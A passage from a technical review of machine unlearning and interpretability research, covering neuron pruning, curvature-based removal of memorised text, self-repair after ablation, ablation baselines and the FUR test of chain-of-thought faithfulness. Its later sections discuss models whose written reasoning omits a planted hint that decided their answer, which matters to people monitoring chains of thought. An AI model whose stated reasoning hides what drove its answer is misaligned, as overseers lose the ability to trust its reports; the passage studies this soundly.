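$$\text{score}(n) = \frac{I(\mathcal{D}_f, n)}{I(\mathcal{D}_r, n) + \epsilon}.$$

Here $I$ is usually the neuron's average absolute activation, and the tiny constant $\epsilon$ prevents division by zero. A neuron that averages 0.6 on code and 0.1 on other text scores about 6, while one that averages 0.9 on both kinds of text scores about 1, even though it is more active. The method deletes the top-scoring 2% of feed-forward neurons, recomputes the scores, and repeats until none are left.

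They tested the language models OPT, Galactica, Pythia and RoBERTa, as well as vision transformers. In the largest OPT model they tested, with 6.7 billion weights, lowering next-token accuracy on code by about 80% also lowered accuracy on general text by about 20%. Stopping earlier lowered accuracy by about 35% on code and 5% on general text. Feed-forward neurons were usually more specialised than the neurons inside attention heads. In a smaller OPT model, the gap between the two accuracy drops peaked at 59.6 points for feed-forward neurons and 28.4 for attention neurons, but in Pythia-1.4B both gaps peaked at about 46.

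Python was harder to separate from other code than code was from general text, as we would expect if programming languages share neurons. The score measures only how strongly a neuron responds, and a very active neuron may have little influence on the output, so the evidence that these neurons matter is the drop in accuracy after they are removed.

### Sorting weights by curvature

Selective pruning finds only the skill that the researcher supplies examples of. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) instead start from the weights and sort them by how widely the model uses them.

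The curvature of the loss is how sharply it bends upwards as the weights move in some direction. Earlier research found high curvature around individual memorised examples, because a small change to the weights is enough to break the memory. Merullo and colleagues argue that averaging over many examples reverses the pattern, so that low average curvature marks weights that few inputs use. Suppose 1,000 memorised passages each depend on their own weight direction, which has a curvature of 100 for that passage and 0 for the others. Each of these directions has an average curvature of 0.1, while a direction with a curvature of 1 for every passage averages 1.

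Computing the curvature of billions of weights exactly is impossible in practice, so they use an approximation called K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). For a weight matrix $W$, let $a$ be the numbers that enter it and $g$ the gradient of the loss with respect to the numbers that leave it. Averaging over about 20 million tokens gives two matrices,

$$A = \mathbb{E}[a a^\top], \qquad G = \mathbb{E}[g g^\top].$$

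The eigenvectors $v_j$ of $A$ are perpendicular input directions, and each eigenvalue $\mu_j$ measures how strongly the inputs extend along its direction. The eigenvectors $u_i$ of $G$ are output directions, with eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ that measure how sensitive the loss is to each. One can then write the weights as a sum of components:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad C_{ij} = u_i^\top W v_j.$$

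Each component reads the input along $v_j$ and writes to the output along $u_i$, and its curvature is approximately $\lambda_i \mu_j$. Merullo and colleagues keep components in descending order of curvature until they account for 60% of the total curvature, and delete the rest. If the $\lambda$ values were 3 and 1 and the $\mu$ values 4 and 1, the four curvatures would be 12, 4, 3 and 1. The first is 60% of the total of 20, so they would delete the other three.

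They applied this to two of the three feed-forward weight matrices in each of layers 23, 24 and 25 of OLMo-2 7B, a 32-layer language model with public training data. The sorting needs no forget set, but they used memorised passages to choose which layers to edit.

### What the model lost

A test on images gives the clearest evidence that the method finds memorised information. Merullo and colleagues trained a vision transformer on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that the network could learn only by memorising them. After the edit, the network gave the memorised label for 3.5% of these images, down from 81.6%, and the true label for 66.5%, up from 10.5%. Accuracy on new images rose from 67.0% to 71.7%, so general damage can't explain the loss of the memorised labels.

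The OLMo-2 test used passages that the model could continue word for word. Given the first 64 tokens, the unedited model reproduced the next 48 exactly in 99.9% of cases, and the edited model in 3.4%. On famous historical quotations, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 16.1%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text. Its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between at each step, rose from 19.0 to 22.8.

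Other skills suffered to very different degrees:

| Task | Share of the original score that remained |
|---|---|
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Recalling facts from memory | 74–86% |
| Answering from a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, the edited model's score fell from 67.5% to 44.7%. In one problem about sheep, its reasoning matched the original model's exactly up to the last sum, where it gave 20 + 80 + 160 as 220. On the quiz questions of TriviaQA, the score fell from 78.0% to 64.8%, but only from 76.0% to 72.0% when the prompt included the relevant Wikipedia page. The edit therefore damaged the model's store of facts much more than its ability to find an answer in a text.

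Merullo and colleagues conclude that arithmetic and fact recall depend on specialised weight directions, while logical reasoning depends on widely shared ones. Differences within fact recall support this conclusion. Accuracy hardly changed for common relations, such as a country's largest city, but fell by 78% of its original value for the rarest, such as a company's chief executive.

### What else could explain the drops

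A comparison with BalancedSubnet (BSN) makes it less likely that the result simply reflects the fragility of arithmetic, where one wrong digit spoils an answer. BSN is an earlier unlearning method that uses examples of memorised and ordinary text to learn which individual weights to delete. It raised perplexity slightly more, to 23.6, yet left the GSM8K score at 61.0%. However, BSN deletes different weights and changes them by a different amount. A stricter control would cut equally large random components from the same three layers.

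Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that specialised directions could equally contain a precise calculating procedure that only arithmetic uses, rather than memorised sums. The average curvature also depends on the text sample. If half of the sample consisted of sums, the directions used for arithmetic would rank higher and might not be removed.

The evidence on logic is weaker than the percentages suggest, because they don't account for guessing. Guessing gets about half of all true-or-false questions right, so a model that had completely lost its skill at Boolean expressions would still keep 65% of the unedited model's score of 76.4%, about the same share as the edited model kept on GSM8K. The edited model's Boolean score rose to 81.2%, so the skill doesn't seem to have suffered. But on puzzles about three, five or seven people who swap objects, the unedited model scored 34.8%, 20.4% and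 15.2%, barely above the 33%, 20% and 14% that guessing would give, so those scores had almost no room to fall.

The published example of improved Boolean reasoning is also unconvincing. The edited model had to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". It wrongly grouped "False or not (True)" together and evaluated it as true, but still reached the right answer because combining anything with False using "and" gives false.

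The result also does not depend entirely on curvature. Singular value decomposition ranks the components of a weight matrix by size, without using any data. Cutting the smallest ones reduced exact recitation to 3.0% on the training passages and 17.5% on the quotations, at about the same perplexity. Curvature did clearly better on the quotations in the smaller 1B model, which still recited 27.7% of them, compared with 39.6% after singular value decomposition.

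Cutting also leaves some of the memory in place. Merullo and colleagues expect it to resurface with further training, and when they shifted the position of the prompts, the length of the exact match rose from 6.6 to 13.3 tokens. Unlearning by gradient steps has the same weakness. *AI Engram* (2026) links the two methods by proving that, under simplified K-FAC assumptions, deleting a memory trace from a layer's weights equals one gradient step on a forgetting loss, rescaled by curvature.

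### When other parts make up for the loss

A network may keep a skill after a cut even if it had been using the removed parts. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that later layers can compensate for a removed layer in a 7-billion-weight language model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They tested the model on 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played.

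Every layer adds its output to the residual stream, so one can calculate how much a layer directly adds to the logit of the model's chosen word. If an attention layer adds 2.0, removing it should lower the logit by at least 2.0, and by more if later layers depend on it. McGrath and colleagues found that, in the middle of the network, later layers restored about 70% of the removed layer's direct contribution on average, so the logit would fall by only about 0.6. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in how later layers changed in response.

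Part of the compensation, named the Hydra effect, comes from another attention layer that contributes more than before. The rest comes from feed-forward blocks that normally lower the chosen word's logit and lower it less once the attention layer is removed. Some researchers had attributed such backups to dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts off. Google DeepMind trained this model without dropout, so its backups must have another cause.

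Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads from several families of models and tested them on ordinary text. The models often compensated for the missing head, but only partly, and the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the logit even rose after a removal.

They traced part of it to plain arithmetic. Before computing the logits, the model divides the residual stream by its overall size $S$. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the division enlarges everything that remains. If the size after removal is $S'$ and the head's direct effect changes by $\Delta D$, then with all other components frozen

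$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta D.$$

If a head contributes 0.5 to a logit of 15 and the ratio $S/S'$ is 1.02, removing the head lowers the logit by 0.51 − 0.30 = 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed its output. By a rough estimate, rescaling offset around 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers, and this part of the repair is not evidence of backups.

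Some of the remaining compensation may reflect how layers normally work together. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that neighbouring layers partly reverse each other in intact models from five of seven families. The average cosine similarity between their outputs was about −0.2, where −1 would mean a complete reversal. If a layer adds 1.0 to a logit and the next layer subtracts 0.7 to correct it, removing the first layer also removes the need for the correction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. The small drop resembles repair, even though the network has no spare copy of the removed layer.

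Real backups also exist, and the best-documented case is in GPT-2, one of the two families without this mutual correction. Given "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small relies on three attention heads to produce "Mary". Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report that removing all three changes the logit margin between the right and wrong names by only 0.28 out of 2.57, because eight other heads take over. Removing the three heads and their backups together does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual removals.

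The backups resemble an input to $\max(a, b)$, which seems irrelevant until the other input is gone. Gong and colleagues therefore measure each candidate head $u$ twice, with the main heads $S$ present and with them removed:

$$\text{score}(u) = E(u \text{ removed, given } S \text{ removed}) - E(u \text{ removed, given } S \text{ present}),$$

where $E$ is the size of the change in the model's output. A backup has a large positive score, and an irrelevant head scores about zero. This needs only two runs of the model per candidate, apart from two shared reference runs, so it avoids testing every combination. A randomly chosen backup ranked above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that examined only the intact model. When they instead removed sets of three other heads that did similar damage, the figure dropped to about 40%, so the score depends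 on which heads are missing and not merely on how much harm their removal does. The method does require someone to have identified the main heads already.

In the curvature experiment, the drop in arithmetic is evidence that arithmetic used the deleted weights. The survival of logic is weaker evidence that logic did not use them, because the six layers after the last edited one could compensate in the same way.

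### What replaces the removed part

Deleting a neuron's weights amounts to fixing its output at zero. Researchers who switch off a component while the network runs can choose another value, so they again face the problem of choosing a baseline. They often use the component's mean output over many inputs, or its output on a different input, which is called resampling.

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) explains that replacing an activation with its mean or a resampled value removes only information that varies across the chosen inputs. If a neuron outputs 5 for every English sentence, its mean over those sentences is also 5, so replacing its output with the mean changes nothing and the neuron appears useless. Replacing the output with zero, however, may ruin the model's grammar. The mean therefore suits a study of how the model picks a name, which should leave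 general grammar intact, but not a test of whether the model needs the neuron at all.

Setting activations to zero is a reasonable way to remove some components. Pochinkov and Schoots chose zero because most feed-forward neurons are at or near zero for most inputs. Zero works less well for whole attention heads. For one head in a small Pythia model, Rushing and Nanda found that zero replacement shrank the residual stream on all of the tokens where the head mattered most, compared with 98.75% of those tokens for mean replacement and 90.66% for resampling. For another head, zero replacement could raise the logit of the correct token even though the head had supported that token. They recommend avoiding zero replacement when possible.

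The choice of replacement value can determine whether a study finds an effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) examined circuits, the sets of components and connections that carry out a task. With resampled values, circuits did slightly better on the kind of input they had been extracted from, and the advantage was statistically significant in every model. With mean values it wasn't significant in any model, and with zeros it disappeared. However, zeroing the 71–95% of connections outside the circuit also left the larger models with an accuracy below 0.4%, which is too low for the test to show much about whether their circuits are specialised for one kind of input.

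There are also objections to using mean values. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) uses them but acknowledges that an average may be a value the model never produces and that its effect on performance can be unpredictable. Resampling between paired prompts misses any component whose output is the same for both prompts, even if the task depends on it.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose the constant that does the least harm:

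$$a^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}\big[\text{loss with the component's output fixed at } a\big].$$

Replacing a component with the constant that minimizes the model's loss gives, by definition, a loss no higher than replacing it with zero or its mean. If removing the component this way still increases the loss, a badly chosen constant cannot be the reason.

### Unlearning as a test of interpretability

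Many interpretability methods are meant to find where a network stores a skill. Unlearning can test such a method by removing the parts the method identifies and checking that the skill disappears while little else changes. The simplest metrics are accuracy on the forget and retain sets. Another is how much further training is needed to restore the skill, since a quick recovery suggests that most of what produced it was still there.

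In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) ran this kind of test on five language models and six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and science questions. They used two attribution methods, one adapted from IG, to find the most important components for each task. They then set those components to zero and, as a control, did the same to random sets of the same size and type.

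When the components were whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks, removing a task's own circuit usually did more harm than the random control. But it lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 points more than removing another task's circuit did with the IG-based method, and by 5.4 points more with the other method. The circuits mostly shared the same feed-forward blocks. Mean replacement led to the same conclusions as replacement with zeros.

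Individual neurons gave the opposite result. Removing a task's own neurons harmed it far more than removing another task's neurons. However, only about 4% of the neurons in the set for a typical example recurred in at least half of the task's examples, compared with 78–89% of the larger components. A method can therefore pass the specificity test and still describe only a small part of what the model does on any one question.

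Passing the test also doesn't show that a method found the only place, or the right one. When the two attribution methods selected larger components for the same task, only 23% of all the components selected appeared in both sets. The IG-based method's circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 56%. Cutting out the parts that read digits would make a network lose arithmetic but keep prose, even if the addition happened elsewhere.

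A correct method may also fail. If two skills share neurons, no choice of neurons will remove one and spare the other. A network can also retain a skill after its main components are removed, because other components can perform the same function.

Any method that optimises for these metrics can also game them. After BSN's edit, OLMo-2 often responded to memorised passages by repeating the word "measure". It sometimes did the same with harmless prompts, adding a string of "measure" after correctly giving "down" as the opposite of "up". BSN still scored better than the curvature edit on average distance from the memorised text, 0.86 compared with 0.70, because nonsense is further from the original than a plausible sentence is. An edit that detects forbidden material and scrambles the output can therefore score well without removing the knowledge. Test passages from the same source as the forget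 set may not reveal this. BSN cut exact recitation to 6.0% on such passages but left it at 60.0% on the historical quotations.

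## Unlearning single steps of a model's written reasoning

A language model can also write its own explanation. When someone tells it to think step by step, it writes a chain of thought, a series of sentences that ends in an answer. The chain reads like a record of how the model reached the answer, even though the model may have reached it some other way.

Deleting a step from the text doesn't reliably show whether the answer depended on it. Suppose a model writes that mercury is denser than the metals in coins and that objects float on denser liquids, then answers that a coin would float on mercury. If a researcher deletes the statement about mercury and the answer stays the same, the fact may still have mattered, because it is still in the model's weights. Replacing the statement with a false one can make it seem to matter when it didn't, because the model may follow an error in the text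 that it would not have needed to reach its original answer.

In *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. Contextual faithfulness is the degree to which the answer depends on the text of the chain of thought. Parametric faithfulness is the degree to which the chain of thought states the knowledge in the weights that the answer depends on. They measure the second kind with a method called Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning steps (FUR), in which they unlearn one step from the weights and then ask the question again without letting the model write any reasoning.

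### How FUR removes a step

The model answers each multiple-choice question once directly and once after writing a chain of reasoning. FUR keeps only the questions on which the two answers agree. It splits the chain into sentences and skips any with fewer than two content words, such as a bare list number. For each remaining sentence, it starts again from the original model, unlearns only that sentence, and records the new direct answer.

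The forget set contains one example for each content word (noun, proper noun, verb, adjective or number) in the sentence. The input $x$ is the text before the word, and the output $y$ to be forgotten is the word itself. The set excludes other words because, in early trials, unlearning every word damaged the model's general ability to write reasoning. The retain set contains content words from four sentences, each from the chain for a different question. Unlearning updates only the second weight matrix in each feed-forward block, because earlier research found that these matrices store facts.

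The unlearning method is negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Ruiqi Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2024 to fix a weakness of gradient ascent. Gradient ascent can keep lowering a word's log-probability without limit, and the model often collapses. NPO instead compares the edited model's probability $\pi_\theta$ with the original model's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y) \in \mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\left(1 + r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

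The loss cannot fall below zero, and it flattens out as the word becomes less likely. FUR adds a term that penalises changes in the model's predictions on the retain set:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} + \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{D}_r}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\Vert\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big)\Big].$$

Differentiating the NPO loss shows how strongly it brakes:

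$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{2 r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\right].$$

At the start $r = 1$, so the fraction is 1 and the update is the same as in gradient ascent. Tutek and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, which keeps the fraction at 0.77 even when a word has become a hundred times less likely. NPO therefore hardly differs from gradient ascent until the change is very large.

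The retain term has no effect on the first update either. The edited and original models are still identical, so the KL divergence is at its minimum and its gradient is zero. FUR makes only five updates per sentence. In one example from Tutek and colleagues, a single update moved all of the probability away from the original answer. That update was in effect one step of gradient ascent on a sentence, with no protection yet for the rest of the model's knowledge.

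### Scoring the edits and the answers

Efficacy measures how much less likely the original sentence has become. Let $M$ be the original model, $M_i$ the model after unlearning sentence $r_i$, and $T$ the number of tokens in that sentence. The printed definition is equivalent to

$$p_M(r_i) = \frac{1}{T} \prod_{j} p_M(r_{i,j} \mid \text{preceding text}), \qquad E_i = 1 - \frac{p_{M_i}(r_i)}{p_M(r_i)}.$$

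Tutek and colleagues don't aim for an efficacy of 1, because a model that gives an ordinary sentence a probability of zero has probably lost its fluency. They measure specificity as the share of answers that stay the same on 20 other questions from the same set, and they check general ability with MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

FF-HARD gives a verdict on the whole chain. It is 1 if unlearning any of the sentences changes the model's direct answer, and 0 otherwise. FF-SOFT scores a single sentence by how much probability the original answer $y$ loses:

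$$\text{FF-SOFT}_i = p_M(y) - p_{M_i}(y).$$

A negative score means the model became more confident in its answer without the sentence. In one published example, the second of four sentences had a negative score and the other three had positive scores.

### How often the answers changed

Tutek and colleagues tested two Llama 3 models, a Mistral model and Phi-3, all open models with 3 to 8 billion weights. They used four sets of about 230 questions each: ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA (both school science), a set about sports, and StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several unstated facts. The version published in November 2025 adds a fifth set, but the figures here are for the first four.

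Across the combinations of model and question set, efficacy ranged from 19% to 72% and specificity from 95% to 99.5%. MMLU scores hardly changed. The high specificity is partly a result of tuning, because for each combination Tutek and colleagues chose the learning rate with the highest efficacy among those whose specificity rounded to at least 95%.

For comparison, they used a test of contextual faithfulness that Tamera Lanham and colleagues proposed in 2023. Another language model, GPT-4o mini, rewrites one sentence of the chain to include a mistake, and the original model answers from the altered text. For a question about whether Eminem would do well at the International Mathematical Olympiad, GPT-4o mini changed the chain's description of him from a skilled rapper to a talented mathematician. The table shows the percentage of questions on which at least one edit changed the answer.

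| Model | ARC-Challenge: FUR / mistake | OpenBookQA: FUR / mistake | Sports: FUR / mistake | StrategyQA: FUR / mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 39.6 / 16.2 | 44.3 / 18.0 | 29.3 / 29.9 | 30.7 / 32.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 64.4 / 31.1 | 68.6 / 45.9 | 64.9 / 65.5 | 71.0 / 48.3 |
| Mistral | 40.0 / 31.6 | 60.0 / 35.7 | 45.3 / 36.8 | 48.2 / 30.2 |
| Phi-3 | 39.1 / 27.6 | 46.2 / 38.5 | 54.0 / 52.2 | 22.2 / 49.7 |

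FUR changed more answers than inserted mistakes did in 12 of the 16 combinations. In two of the four exceptions, both on Sports, the difference was a single question. The largest exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where inserted mistakes changed more than twice as many answers as FUR. Efficacy was also lowest there, at 18.7%, so the most likely explanation is that the unlearning was too weak.

Tutek and colleagues suggest that contextual tests may underestimate faithfulness. The table can't show this, because the two percentages measure responses to different kinds of damage. A higher learning rate would raise FUR's figures for the same chains, and a more blatant mistake could raise the other test's figures.

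The filter on questions also limits what the results cover. FUR examines the direct answer, which the model gives without a chain, and assumes that a model that reaches the same answer both ways used the same knowledge. But the model might have recalled the answer when responding directly and derived it only when writing a chain. FUR also excludes every question on which the chain changed the answer, although those are the cases where the written reasoning most clearly affected it. Writing a chain raised accuracy by more than ten points in only one of the 16 combinations, so the models could answer most of the questions about as well without one. Tutek and colleagues avoided arithmetic because factual information is easier to unlearn.

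### How much did the model forget?

By the printed formula, a high efficacy doesn't require much forgetting. The factor $1/T$ cancels when one divides by $p_M(r_i)$, which leaves one minus the product of the token ratios. If every token in a 20-token sentence becomes 3% less likely, then

$$E = 1 - 0.97^{20} = 0.46.$$

A model that gives each word almost the same probability as before would therefore score 46%. But Tutek and colleagues call the quantity length-normalised, which usually means taking the $T$-th root of the product rather than dividing by $T$. With the root, the same edit would score 3%.

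A later experiment suggests that the released code doesn't compute the printed product. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) adapted that code for *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* and ran it on Gemma 3, a Google model with 4 billion weights. At the highest learning rate, the edited model changed its answers to 58% to 69% of unrelated questions, yet efficacy reached only about 80%. Under the printed formula, the probability of each token in a 20-token sentence would have fallen by only 8% on average, which seems implausibly little for such a badly damaged model. The code may average over tokens, in which case the original edits were stronger than the formula implies. The figures may also include the early updates, which would lower the average.

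Whichever formula is used, efficacy tests only the exact wording of the sentence. A model that becomes less likely to write "mercury is denser than copper" might still state the fact in other words or use it to answer a question. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* reports that existing unlearning methods mostly suppress a concept while the model runs and barely change the weights that encode it.

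### Answers that flip by accident

An edit can also change an answer without removing anything relevant to it. A specificity of 97% means that 3% of answers to other questions changed after an average edit. FF-HARD gives the model several chances to change its answer, because one flip anywhere in the chain is enough. If the flips are independent, five edits that each flip 3% of answers produce at least one flip in

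$$1 - 0.97^5 = 14\%$$

of the questions, even if no sentence in the chain matters.

The number of chances for a flip may be larger. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues reran FUR with most of the original code and settings in *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (2026). They describe FF-HARD as counting a flip after any of the five updates for any sentence. Five sentences would then give 25 edited models, and 25 independent chances would produce at least one flip 53% of the time. The true rate should be well below 53%, because successive updates for one sentence are far from independent and the same few uncertain questions probably account for many of the flips. Neither calculation can replace a control that applies equally strong but irrelevant edits to the same questions and counts flips in the same way.

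Mitsuhashi and colleagues ran two such controls. In the first, they unlearned a sentence from another chain, chosen to have a similar length and as few content words as possible in common with the real step. In the second, they shuffled the words of the real step, which keeps its vocabulary but destroys most of its meaning. These are the percentages of changed answers for Llama 3 8B:

| Question set | Real step | Irrelevant step | Shuffled step |
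|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

Unlearning irrelevant sentences changed about three fifths as many answers as unlearning the real reasoning steps. For example, when asked which of four objects best illustrates the refraction of light, the model chose eyeglasses. It changed its answer after unlearning a step about eyeglasses refracting light, but also after unlearning a sentence about something that takes decades to decompose, so the first change is weaker evidence for FUR than it looks.

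Most of the irrelevant edits had a specificity above 95%, so they would have passed the original check for collateral damage. They also left the real step largely intact, lowering its probability by only about a ninth as much as the real edits did. Most of the flips they caused must therefore come from general disturbance rather than from accidentally removing the step.

Mitsuhashi and colleagues subtract the control rate from FUR's rate, which leaves 14.2 points for irrelevant steps and 11.6 for shuffled ones. Subtraction slightly understates the effect, because a question that flips by accident can't be counted again when it flips for a good reason. If the two kinds of flip are independent and a fraction $g$ of questions flip for a good reason, then

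$$1 - (1 - g)(1 - 0.221) = 0.363,$$

which gives $g = 18\%$. So FUR does detect something that depends on the content of the step, but in perhaps one question in six instead of one in three.

The controls may also be too severe. A model's own sentence usually consists of words to which it gave a high probability, while an irrelevant or shuffled sentence contains many unlikely words. The gradient of a word's log-probability with respect to its logit is $1 - p$, so it is 0.1 when the word's probability is 0.9 and 0.99 when it is 0.01. Unlearning an unlikely word can therefore change the weights more, although many training programs rescale their steps and would reduce the difference. Mitsuhashi and colleagues acknowledge that some sentences may change the weights more than others. Matching the edits by the size of the weight change, instead of by sentence length, would show whether the controls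 are too severe.

They also tested other model sizes. Llama 3.2 3B changed its answers most often, but much of that high rate appeared in the controls too. With a 70-billion-weight model, unlearning the real steps changed answers only slightly more often than the controls did. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that larger models have more redundant routes to an answer. But they used the learning rate chosen for the 8B model, so the edits may have been badly tuned for the larger one. Longer chains also produced more flips, but the rate rose for both the controls and the real edits, as expected from the calculation above.

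*Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) uses FUR, with the default settings, to measure parametric faithfulness. A FUR score could change because the model's answers flip more or less easily, so studies that compare models or training methods need the controls as much as the original experiment did.

### Stronger edits and the lower bound

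Tutek and colleagues found a correlation of 0.935 between efficacy, meaning how thoroughly a step is unlearned, and how often the answer changes. They interpret this as evidence that the chains are generally faithful. But each point in that correlation is an average for one combination of model, question set and learning rate. Raising the learning rate increases efficacy and also disturbs the rest of the model, so efficacy and changed answers would rise together even if every change were a side effect of that disturbance.

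Zaman and Srivastava's tuning runs for Gemma on OpenBookQA illustrate this:

| Learning rate | Efficacy | Specificity | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 | 2.0% | 99.8% | 3.3% |
| 0.000003 | 14.7% | 98.9% | 43.3% |
| 0.000005 | 31.0% | 94.3% | 56.7% |
| 0.00001 | 52.0% | 88.2% | 83.3% |
| 0.0001 | 79.4% | 31.8% | 100.0% |

The learning rate can't affect how faithful the original chains were, yet changing it moves the score from 3% to 100%. Across all 21 tuning runs on three question sets, the rate of changed answers correlates at 0.97 with efficacy and at 0.84 with the share of unrelated answers that changed. The second correlation is high enough that the accidental explanation should be taken seriously. Plotting the answer changes caused by real steps against those caused by irrelevant steps at each learning rate would be much more informative than the original correlation.

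The same problem undermines the claim that FF-HARD is a lower bound on faithfulness. Tutek and colleagues say an answer might stay the same because the unlearning failed, because the model had another valid route to the answer, or because the chain was unfaithful. Only the last counts against the chain, so they conclude that the true share of faithful chains is at least as high as the measured one. This would follow if every flip were genuine, but irrelevant sentences flip 22% of answers, so the measured rate can be too high as well as too low.

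FF-HARD is also lenient by definition. It counts a chain of eight sentences as faithful even if only one of them matters, on the argument that one such sentence captures the gist of the model's reasoning. This may be reasonable for a chain of three sentences, but readers learn very little from it about which parts of a long chain to trust. FF-SOFT is better for that, provided one subtracts the score of an equally strong irrelevant edit.

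### Human ratings and rewritten chains

Tutek and colleagues asked people to rate, on a scale from 1 to 5, how well a step supported the model's answer. Across 100 steps, the correlation between these ratings and FF-SOFT was only 0.15. The correlation rose to 0.27 when they left out the steps whose removal made the model more confident.

They conclude that the steps a model relies on are often not the ones that people find convincing, and that models may need special training to write chains that are both faithful and plausible. However, a noisy score would also correlate weakly with human ratings. If a large part of FF-SOFT reflects how easily a particular answer flips, people can't predict that part from the content of a sentence. The experiment can't separate the two explanations without an estimate of how much FF-SOFT varies between equally strong edits.

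Tutek and colleagues also examined the reasoning that the models wrote after unlearning. GPT-4o mini judged that the old and new chains supported different answers in 67% to 94% of cases, depending on the model and question set. In one example, the model's new chain gave reasons against its original answer. The researchers take this as evidence that unlearning affected the model's underlying reasoning and not just its choice of letter.

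The result is less impressive because they included only cases in which the edited model had changed its answer both with and without a chain. A chain that ends in a new answer will usually support it, whatever caused the change. Mitsuhashi and colleagues also compared the wording of the chains before and after unlearning, and found that unlearning irrelevant or shuffled sentences changed it substantially too. A change in the chain therefore doesn't show that the model lost the particular knowledge in the step.

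### Chains that leave out a hint

Zaman and Srivastava used FUR to challenge another test of faithfulness. That test adds a hint to the question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours answer B. If the model switches to B without mentioning the hint in its chain, the test classifies the chain as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava tried three kinds of hint, including one hidden in the question's metadata and one that marked the suggested answer with black squares. For the three smaller models they tested, at least 80% of the chains failed in every setting.

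They then applied FUR to the failed chains, leaving the hint in the question. Adding up their results across hints and question sets, unlearning a step changed the answer for 304 of 400 usable chains from Llama 3.2 3B (76%), 94 of 122 from Llama 3 8B (77%) and 809 of 3,155 from Gemma (26%). They argue that many chains that omit the hint are incomplete rather than unfaithful, because the steps they do contain still affect the answer.

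The Llama 3 8B results are weak evidence for this because only 122 of 2,503 failed chains were usable. The model often wrote an empty chain after a hint, and FUR also requires it to give the same answer with and without reasoning. On OpenBookQA with black squares, no failed chains were usable.

The high rates for the Llama models are also suspicious. On OpenBookQA with the professor's hint, unlearning changed 94% of the 3B model's answers, compared with 69% in the original experiment without hints. Chains written to support a planted answer seem unlikely to be more faithful than ordinary ones. A simpler explanation is that hinted answers are less stable, so almost any edit to the model changes them. Unlearning irrelevant sentences from the same models would test this, but Zaman and Srivastava don't report this control.

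Zaman and Srivastava used a language model to decide which chains mentioned the hint. On 100 hand-labelled chains, it found only 31% of those that acknowledged the hint's influence, so some chains may have been wrongly counted as failing the hint test. When Zaman and Srivastava repeated the analysis on chains that contained none of the hint's words, the results barely changed.

Even with perfect controls, FUR couldn't overturn a result from the hint test, because the two tests measure different things. FUR tests whether the answer depends on what the chain states, and the hint test checks whether the chain omits something that influenced the answer. A model might write three true facts about glaciers, all of which affect its answer, but leave out the professor's remark that decided it. Its chain would pass FUR and fail the hint test, and someone who monitors chains for hidden influences would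 be right to worry about that failure.

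## Unlearning an algorithm and asking the model to reinvent it

When a language model produces a known result, such as an algorithm, it may be recalling the result or deriving it. Its written reasoning can't show which, because a model can write a plausible derivation of a result it remembers. A fair test would use a model retrained without the result, but retraining for every result would take far too much computation. *Unlearning as Ablation* (Yang, 2025) suggested unlearning the result instead and then asking the model to derive it.

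### The proposal

Yang defines the forget-closure of a theorem or algorithm $T$, written $\mathcal{F}(T)$, as $T$ together with everything that would reveal it. That includes proofs, code, paraphrases, the intermediate results that lead to $T$, and chains of separate facts from which $T$ follows. The experimenter unlearns the whole closure and then gives the model only a permitted set of axioms and tools. The model succeeds if its proof passes a proof checker such as Lean, or if its program passes a hidden set of test cases.

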